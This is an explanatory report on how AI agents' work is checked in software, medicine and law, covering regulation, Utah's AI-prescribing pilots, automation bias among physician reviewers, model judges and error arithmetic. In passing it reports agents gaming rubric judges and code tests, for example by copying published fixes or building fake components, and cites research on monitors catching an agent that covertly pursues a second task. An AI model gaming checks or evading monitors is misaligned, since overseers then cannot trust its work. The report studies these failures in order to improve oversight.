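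Measuring a judge's agreement with experts only before training is weak protection, because training can make the judge's errors more common. Suppose 1% of a model's answers include a confident but empty sentence that the judge always mistakes for a sound legal argument. If the judge is right about everything else, it agrees with experts 99% of the time. But answers with the sentence earn a high reward, so training makes the sentence more common. Once half of the answers include it, the judge is wrong half of the time.

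Sun and colleagues try to limit this problem by rejecting any task that can be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks correct. When they need a model as a judge, they give it narrow yes-or-no questions about specific evidence, and a program adds up the results. This works for checking whether a memo cites the right clause of a contract, but less well for deciding whether a client should accept a settlement, which depends on how the client feels about risk, cost and delay.

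Agents can exploit code tests as well as rubrics, but reinforcement learning has still made coding agents much better. When developers found agents copying published fixes or building fake components, they changed the tests or the environment. Lawyers and doctors can repair rubrics in the same way, but they take longer to find flaws because a misleading memo does not fail visibly, as faulty code often does. Rubric training will therefore probably help sooner with work that has a documented answer, such as finding a contract clause or calculating a dose, than with advice whose quality even experts dispute.

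## What checks must work pass in software, medicine and law?

Consider three routine tasks that someone might give an agent. A developer wants it to repair the login page that accepts empty passwords. The woman with adrenal insufficiency wants another 90 days of hydrocortisone, which replaces her missing cortisol. The leasing company has sued the freight company for unpaid rent on the broken trailers, so the freight company's lawyer needs a brief for a federal court. Six properties affect how much checking each task needs:

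| | Login repair | Prescription renewal | Court brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as correct | The fault is gone and nothing else breaks | The medicine and dose still suit the patient | The law is real, accurately described and complete, and the argument persuades |
| How soon an error shows | Often in seconds, but a security hole can stay hidden for years | Days to months, or never | Usually when the other side replies, or never |
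| What a check costs | Seconds of computer time and some of a colleague's | A few minutes of a doctor's time, or more with a blood test | Hours of a lawyer's reading |
| Whether anyone can undo the action | Usually, apart from leaked or deleted data | The patient can stop the medicine, but harm may remain | The lawyer can correct the brief, but a lost claim may be gone |
| Who is harmed | Users and the company | The patient | The client, and sometimes the court and the other side |
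| Who answers for it | The company, and rarely the programmer | The prescriber | The lawyer who signs, and often the firm |

Even the renewal, which looks simplest because the agent only has to repeat a doctor's earlier decision, can be wrong if the woman's dose has become too low. No error message appears, and she may feel tired for another three months.

The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for invented or misdescribed cases in the brief, a check that the renewal lacks. This check works much better for false statements than for omissions, because that lawyer has no reason to point out a strong argument the brief left out.

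### How software teams check a change

Software developers choose most of their own checks. On a login page, for example, a type checker scans the code without running it for values of the wrong kind, such as a missing password where the program requires text. It can rule out many such mistakes but can't determine whether the page should refuse an empty password. Tests run the code to check whether the page refuses one, and a colleague then reviews the change for problems that neither the type checker nor the tests would catch.

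Many companies also use a staged release, in which a small share of users get the new version first. Suppose a site handles 240,000 logins an hour and the repair wrongly rejects one in 50. A full release would lock out 4,800 people in the first hour, while a release to 1% of users would lock out 48. An alarm could detect the failures, and the team could restore the previous version. But if the repair didn't stop intruders from logging in with an empty password, the alarm wouldn't detect the problem, because those logins would look like any other successful login.

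Few laws require an ordinary software company to run particular checks from this list, though privacy laws and contracts still apply. Programmers don't need a licence. Most faults can be reversed, and the company bears much of the cost of its own failures.

Regulators demand much more when a fault could kill someone. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers work out the worst effect a failure could have. If the effect is catastrophic, the software must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them. Software whose failure would not affect safety has no objectives to meet. One of the strictest requirements is that tests show each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For example, if a warning sounds when an aircraft is both low and fast, the tests must show that changing only the height or only the speed can change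 whether it sounds.

Medical-device software has a similar standard, IEC 62304, with three classes based on the injury a failure could cause. The same lines of code may therefore need no outside approval on a shopping site but extensive documentation in an insulin pump. Both standards base the amount of checking on the possible harm, so using a more accurate coding agent would not move a program into a lower class.

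### When software becomes a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists four conditions for the exclusion, and a product must meet all of them:

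- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the reasons for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Until January 2026, the FDA counted software as a device if it recommended a single treatment instead of a list of options. The agency now intends not to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that these products still fail the legal test for exclusion. The FDA has only chosen not to regulate them, and it could reverse that decision.

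Whether software needs FDA review also depends on how urgent the decision is. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as blood pressure and smoking history can avoid review, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't, because a doctor who has to act at once may have no time to question the recommendation. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which is known as automation bias.

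The exclusion does not cover tools for patients. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's device policies still apply to patient and caregiver software that meets the definition of a device. Covington notes that FDA has not explained how it will regulate newer products such as AI-generated prescription renewals.

A system that drafts a prescription renewal for a doctor to check arguably qualifies for the exclusion. If the same system sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy, no health professional receives a recommendation or reviews the reasons for it, so the system seems to fail two of the four conditions. Removing the doctor could therefore make the software a medical device, even if its accuracy had improved.

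After the FDA approves a model, the manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect the model's safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what risks it carries. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

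This works well for an image-reading program whose manufacturer plans to retrain it on pictures from a new scanner. It works less well for replacing a general-purpose language model with its successor, because the manufacturer can't describe in advance how the new model will behave. The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra would have passed a plan that tested only diagnoses, even though the newer model did worse on required actions in KlinikeBench.

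### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than the FDA's guidance by letting AI systems prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). By October 2026, the office had pilots with four companies: Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

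Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 and covers renewals of about 190 common medicines. The original list, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), includes hydrocortisone for adrenal insufficiency. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the details with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses, blood tests and whether the medicine is working.

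If the answers raise no concern, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. It must refer complex or conflicting cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

If the woman with adrenal insufficiency tells the system how tired she has become, it should refer her to a doctor. If she blames her job for the tiredness and doesn't mention it, the system could renew a dose that is too low. A clinician with her chart might notice the problem in her recent results. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who warn in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents do not show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," the researchers write. Under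 the agreement, the system does ask patients whether they have had the appropriate tests.

Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. Its system must hand over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

Nolla Health's system goes further by issuing first prescriptions. Its one-year pilot covers only creams and other treatments applied to the skin for mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a doctor. The app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

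All three companies start with full review by doctors and then loosen it in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's stages, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes Legion's.

| Pilot | A doctor approves each prescription first | A doctor reviews each one afterwards | A doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
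| Legion: psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla: first acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Sample each week |

Legion must also reach more than 98% agreement with doctors in its first stage, which allows at most four disagreements in the 250 decisions. In the second stage, it must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine in 1,000. Doctronic's agreement also makes this rate a benchmark but doesn't specify a number.

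Nolla's system has the shortest period of advance approval, even though it makes a new medical decision. This is reasonable if the stages reflect possible harm, since a poorly chosen acne cream is usually less dangerous than an inappropriate blood thinner. Reviewing a prescription after the patient has started treatment is also a weaker safeguard for a blood thinner than for a cream.

### What happened in the Doctronic pilot

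Doctors objected early to the pilot. In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement too late, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's head, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit.

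The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer about the first stage, but the board was mainly worried about what would follow it. The state later removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

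Doctors were still reviewing all renewals in July. Nonalgorithmic reports that the limit of 250 applies separately to each group of medicines, which would help explain the slow progress, but the agreement refers simply to the first 250 patients.

Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's AI office, had already called the system too cautious because it often sent uncontroversial cases to doctors. Such caution protects patients but reduces the time the system saves.

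Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety concerns in 13 of the renewals under review. Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the number reviewed, so an error rate can't be calculated. But the 13 cases do show that a lack of reported harm is weak evidence that the decisions were right, because patients may recover, change medicines or never connect a problem to the renewal.

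There is even less evidence that patients benefit. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages, but no robust data. The state plans to measure most benefits in later stages.

### What a lawyer's signature means

Courts rely on the person who signs a brief and don't check in advance how it was written. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign each brief, or the party must sign if they have no lawyer. By presenting the brief to the court, that person certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that the legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence.

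A lawyer who files an AI-written brief without reading the cited cases has therefore made a false promise, even if every citation is right. Courts usually find out only when something is wrong. The judge can then impose a penalty large enough to deter a repeat, normally on the firm as well as the lawyer. If the opponent asks for the penalty, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the brief.

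In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion explains how lawyers' existing duties apply, but it is advisory because each state makes its own rules for lawyers. Lawyers must understand the tools they use, protect clients' secrets, supervise the work and charge reasonable fees. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate does not always have to read all the rest. But lawyers must check the citations and legal analysis in any document before filing it in court.

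The duty of candour to the court covers some omissions. Suppose the freight company's lawyer argues that the company could stop paying rent, but knows of the Virginia statute that requires it to keep paying. If the leasing company's lawyer doesn't mention the statute, the freight company's lawyer must. An agent that leaves the statute out could make its brief more persuasive but put the lawyer in breach of professional rules.

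Courts have different rules on AI use. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of a brief prepared with generative AI. The neighbouring Eastern District reminds lawyers that they must verify computer-generated content. The Supreme Court of Illinois allows AI use without disclosure. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a certification rule but dropped it in 2024, after lawyers objected that existing duties were enough.

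Disclosure helps a judge decide where to look more carefully, but it doesn't make a citation correct. It may also become less informative as AI use spreads, because nearly every brief would carry the same notice. A duty to verify applies equally to errors made by software, junior lawyers and the person signing.

Selling legal advice directly to the public is a separate problem because US states generally let only licensed lawyers practise law. A person can use a chatbot to prepare their own case, but a company must have a lawyer in federal court. The freight company therefore couldn't file an agent's brief without a lawyer, however good the brief was. Software makers can usually sell blank forms, but advice tailored to one person's dispute may count as unauthorised practice. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a supervised programme that relaxes some of these limits.

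Consumer law also applies. The US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", because the company had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement that became final in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and can't make such claims without evidence.

### The EU AI Act in hospitals and courts

Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device rules require such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Systems that sort emergency patients by urgency are also high-risk.

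In law, the high-risk category covers systems that help a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case. If a judge's assistant used AI to find out whether the freight company owed rent, the system would be high-risk. It normally wouldn't be if a lawyer asked it the same question while writing a brief. The judge's decision binds both sides, while an opponent can challenge the brief. Systems used for purely administrative court work, such as removing names from judgments, aren't high-risk either.

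The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, keep records, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and design each system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act leaves final judicial decisions to humans.

The original deadlines for these obligations were 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as courts and emergency triage, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Existing rules on medical devices, data protection and professional conduct apply in the meantime.

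### Fewer errors do not settle who is responsible

Some of these requirements exist to find errors, and others to ensure that somebody answers for them. A more accurate agent affects the two differently:

| Requirement | Main purpose | What changes if the agent makes fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's staged review by doctors | Finding errors | Doctors can review a sample instead of every case |
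| Checking a tool's contract summaries under Opinion 512 | Finding errors | The lawyer may be able to check fewer contracts |
| FDA review of a device | Showing that it is safe and effective | The product passes more easily but still needs review |
| A signature under Rule 11 | Assigning responsibility | Nothing |
| A patient's right to sue | Assigning responsibility | Fewer patients need it |
| A professional licence | Both | The case for testing skill weakens, but someone still has to answer to patients or clients |

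A system that handled a million prescription renewals a year and got only one in 10,000 wrong would still give 100 patients the wrong medicine or dose. Each patient would need to know who must correct the mistake and pay for any harm.

A doctor who renews a prescription is easy to identify, answers to a licensing board and carries malpractice insurance. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers argue that automated renewal spreads responsibility among the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic's terms deny that a doctor–patient relationship exists, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but these terms may make them hard to use.

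One solution is for the AI company to accept the liability a doctor would have had. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, and an insurer could charge less as errors become rarer. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello observes that courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

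The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts some responsibility to manufacturers. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. A patient harmed by a faulty prescribing system might be able to claim, but the freight company couldn't claim for money it lost through bad legal advice, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

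AI can also create new duties for professionals. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue that malpractice law may require clinicians to ask whether patients have received prescribing advice from a chatbot. In one study, ChatGPT found no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the blood-pressure medicine verapamil, a combination any prescriber would recognise as dangerous.

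Requiring a professional's name on every decision would make responsibility clear, but it could punish someone who had no real chance to prevent the error. Utah's agreement with Doctronic allows a named prescriber to rely on the AI and never deal with the patient, and the state will not take licensing action against the doctor for doing so. This is fairer to the doctor, but a patient who gets a wrong prescription has one fewer person to hold to account.

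## How well do people and models catch an agent's errors?

Many rules require a person to review an agent's work, but a review protects people only if the reviewer notices the errors. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors. Of 100 outputs, ten are wrong and the reviewer catches eight, which leaves a residual error of 2%. In general, if the agent's error rate is $e$ and the reviewer's detection rate is $d$, the residual error is $e(1-d)$.

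### When delegation pays

Suppose also that a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 15 minutes to review, and that the reviewer redoes the work by hand whenever she finds an error. A delegated task then takes $15 + 0.08 \times 60 = 19.8$ minutes on average, which saves about 40 minutes. In exchange, she accepts a 2% chance of an uncaught error. Delegation pays only while such an error costs less than $40.2/0.02 = 2{,}010$ minutes, or about 33 hours of work. If $H$ is the time by hand and $R$ the time to review, the break-even cost is

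$$C = \frac{H(1-ed)-R}{e(1-d)}.$$

The detection rate barely affects the time saved, but it has a large effect on how costly an error the team can tolerate:

| Detection rate | Time saved per task | Residual error | Break-even cost of an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 minutes | 5% | 14 hours |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2% | 33 hours |
| 95% | 39 minutes | 0.5% | 131 hours |

Thirty-three hours of work costs far more than a clumsy error message on a login page, but could cost far less than a security hole that exposes customers' data.

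The calculation assumes that people make no mistakes when they do the task by hand. If they get 1% of tasks wrong, delegation adds only about 1.1 errors per 100 tasks, and the break-even point rises to about 62 hours per error. If they get 3% wrong, delegation leaves fewer errors than working by hand. Reviewers also reject some correct work, and if this one rejected a tenth of it, the break-even point would fall to 29 hours. The formula leaves out the time spent writing instructions and treats all errors as equally serious and equally easy to find.

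### Physicians who receive wrong advice

The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, and the best evidence on it comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

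That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the planted errors didn't lower scores on those three, physicians lost about 28 points on each flawed case. The loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

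*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often physicians reject a wrong answer. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 (65%).

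Physicians were much less likely to keep their own answer when they thought a cited source supported the system's wrong one. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source did. These numbers are small, and questions with a misleading source may also have been harder. The physicians had worked out their own answer first, an advantage many reviewers lack. A lawyer who starts from an agent's brief has nothing to compare it with, and a real case that seems to support the argument may reassure her in the same way.

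Pathologists did much better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or 0.2% of all observations, a pathologist adopted the AI's error and became less accurate as a result. This is close to a residual error rate but somewhat lower, because it leaves out cases the pathologist would have misread anyway. The pathologists probably did well partly because they could look at the same tissue as the AI. A physician who reads a summary of a patient's history can't check it as easily.

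### Physicians who oversee an AI system

In those studies, physicians used AI to answer questions. Google tested a setup closer to supervising an agent in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). A version of its medical system AMIE, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, interviewed actors who played patients in 60 cases. AMIE gave no advice during the interview. Afterwards it drafted a medical note with a diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician could edit the drafts, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

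The overseeing physicians approved the message in 93.3% of cases, with or without edits. Independent physicians who compared the notes before and after editing found that the edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only four of the 60 cases and lowered it in 13. An automatic grader judged AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of cases, so many drafts had little to improve. But the leading diagnosis was wrong in the other 11 cases, more than the four that the edits improved.

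The physicians caught some kinds of error more reliably than others. They consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented, and they often added missing advice to seek more urgent care. But the independent raters approved of the final decision in only half of the cases. Some of the disapproval may reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors, and some edits only shortened AMIE's long notes. The same physicians' editing was also weak when they reviewed notes by less experienced doctors, improving the diagnosis in a fifth of cases.

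Overseeing AMIE took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. At that ratio, reviewing the 60-minute task in the example above would take 36 minutes instead of 15. The saving would fall from 40 minutes to 19, and the break-even loss per uncaught error would fall from 33 hours to 16.

Google's later study with real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used live supervision instead. A physician watched each conversation over a shared screen and could step in before any harm occurred. This is safer than reading a note afterwards, but it saves less of the physician's time. Technical problems with the video call were also a recurring complaint.

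Adding a physician to a strong AI system does not always improve the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. To improve accuracy, a reviewer must fix more wrong answers than she introduces, which becomes harder as the AI improves.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

A reviewer also needs the skill to recognise errors, and may lose it without practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. In examinations done without the software,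 doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced it, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Other differences between the two periods could still explain it. Or the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect the software to point things out. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas within months.

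A larger trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. They found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before the software, 31.5% with it and 30.0% after its removal. Comparing before and after gave an odds ratio of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.11). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is well below that range, although the two studies counted different growths. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

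Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, but there is no firm evidence for it. The doctors in both studies also kept doing the examinations themselves. A lawyer who hands all her research to an agent gives up much more practice, and neither study can show how that affects her ability to review the agent's work.

### How much time developers spend on checking

For software, METR has measured whether AI saves time once developers have checked and repaired its output. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, so a team can't rely on its own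 impression of whether delegating to AI saves time.

Screen recordings showed that developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing or cleaning up the output, and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted less than 44% of what the tools generated. Rejected output wastes the time the developer spent asking for it and reading it. If a developer rejected 56% of delegated tasks and redid them by hand, delegation would save time only if prompting, waiting and reviewing together took less than 44% of the time needed to do the task by hand.

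Those tools are now old. In a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. The true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and other developers declined to take part.

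Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long either task took. As agents do more of the work unattended, developers spend a larger share of their time on each task giving instructions and checking results. Neither trial measured how many errors the developers missed, so the data show part of the time that review takes but not the share of errors it catches.

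### Rare errors and missing content

Better agents make fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Someone who reads 20 outputs a day will see two errors a day if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and one every 50 working days if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained automation bias by how people divide limited attention. A reviewer who almost never finds an error has good reason to give more of her attention to other work.

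*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much radiologists can trust an AI after a short run of good advice. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experiment did not vary how often errors occurred, so it can't show how much the rarity of errors affects whether people catch them.

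A better agent can let fewer errors through even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%. The share of outputs with an uncaught error still drops from 2% to 0.5%, although a team that assumed constant detection would expect 0.2%. The reviewer also has to read an average of 200 outputs for every error she catches, up from 12.5. At 15 minutes per output, she spends 50 hours per caught error instead of about three.

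The detection rate is hard to measure when errors are rare. Estimating a rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 known errors, and an agent that is wrong 1% of the time makes that many in about 6,000 outputs. A team can plant errors instead, as the researchers in Pakistan did. But half of the cases given to the group that received planted errors contained one, and reviewers who see errors that often may be more alert than they would be at work.

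Omissions are hard to catch even when they are common, because a missing referral or statute leaves no sentence to question. Fluent writing probably adds to the problem by making an incomplete answer seem complete, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

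Reviewers who are good at catching false statements may therefore still miss many errors. In the NOHARM study of medical advice, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. If a physician caught 90% of the harmful recommendations but only 30% of the omissions, she would catch about 42% of the severe errors overall.

### Models as reviewers

A model doesn't get tired or bored, and it can review thousands of outputs for little money. How well its verdicts match people's depends on the kind of work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two specialised classifiers and three fast, inexpensive language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each judged whether, or how well, a piece of work met given criteria. The table shows how often their verdicts matched human ones.

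| Work under review | Worst to best judge | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Students' chemistry answers | 76% to 81% | |
| Chatbot replies about health | 70% to 80% | |
| Answers to everyday questions | 65% to 72% | 68% from knowing only whether ChatGPT or a person wrote the answer |
| Language learners' essays | 13% to 51% | 51% for one human rater against the others |

The essay scores are low partly because a judge had to pick the exact level on a scale, while the chemistry and health criteria were either met or unmet. In Vals AI's legal research test, GPT-5.4 agreed with attorneys about as often as the attorneys agreed with each other.

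A judge that usually agrees with experts may still catch few errors. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with experts on 90% of outputs and catches no errors. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both good and bad work agrees with experts less often but is far more useful, because it catches eight of the ten errors in every 100 outputs. It also rejects 18 of the 90 good outputs, which someone then has to recheck.

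Agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that both experts and online crowdworkers had rated. Scores from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so their ratings weren't random. A single expert's ratings correlated with the other experts' at 0.76 on average, compared with 0.55 for the model's. The model is old, and the experts had seen each other's first scores, which probably raised their agreement. Even so, a company that advertises "agreement with humans" should specify which people its judge was compared with.

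Adding a second judge helps only a little because models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that Jev, one of the classifiers, made with the most confidence. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

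In the example at the start of this section, the first reviewer misses two errors per 100 outputs. A second reviewer who independently catches 80% of them would leave 0.4, while one who also misses 96% of them would leave 1.9. The 96% figure applies only to Jev's most confident errors, so a second judge may do somewhat better on the rest.

The same problem can arise between a reviewing model and the agent it reviews. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study of more than 350 models in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If an agent misreads a rule on finance leases, a model from another company may misread it the same way and approve the brief. The reviewer's strength also matters. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests in which one model monitored an agent for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task.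 The detection rate depended on the monitor's strength relative to the agent's, so a team that upgrades its agent may have to upgrade the reviewer too.

Other models may be more useful for directing a person's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately written errors into three of the suggestions. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. It may also overstate the benefit in practice, because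 other models may recognise a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made too.

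## What makes agents more reliable over long tasks?

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. Repairing 90% of its mistakes raises that chance to about 90%, the same as getting 99.9% of steps right without repairs.

### Checking work before moving on

The timing of a check matters as well as its quality. Suppose a perfect check shows whether all the work since the last check is right, and the agent redoes that stretch if it isn't. With an error rate of $e$ per step and a check every $m$ steps, a task of $n$ steps takes an average of $n/(1-e)^m$ steps of work. For a 1,000-step task at 99% accuracy, this gives:

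| The agent checks its work | Average steps of work |
|---|---|
| After every step | 1,010 |
| Every 10 steps | 1,106 |
| Every 100 steps | 2,732 |
| Only at the end | 23 million |

Frequent checks save so much work because the agent never has to redo more than the steps since the last check. But checks take time. If each one takes as long as five steps, checking after every step brings the total to about 6,060 steps, while checking every 20 steps brings it to about 1,530. A coding agent can save time in the same way by running a few quick tests after each edit and the full test suite only before it submits the change.

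Medicine allows far fewer useful checks during a task. An agent could confirm within seconds that it had entered a referral, but not that a new dose was helping.

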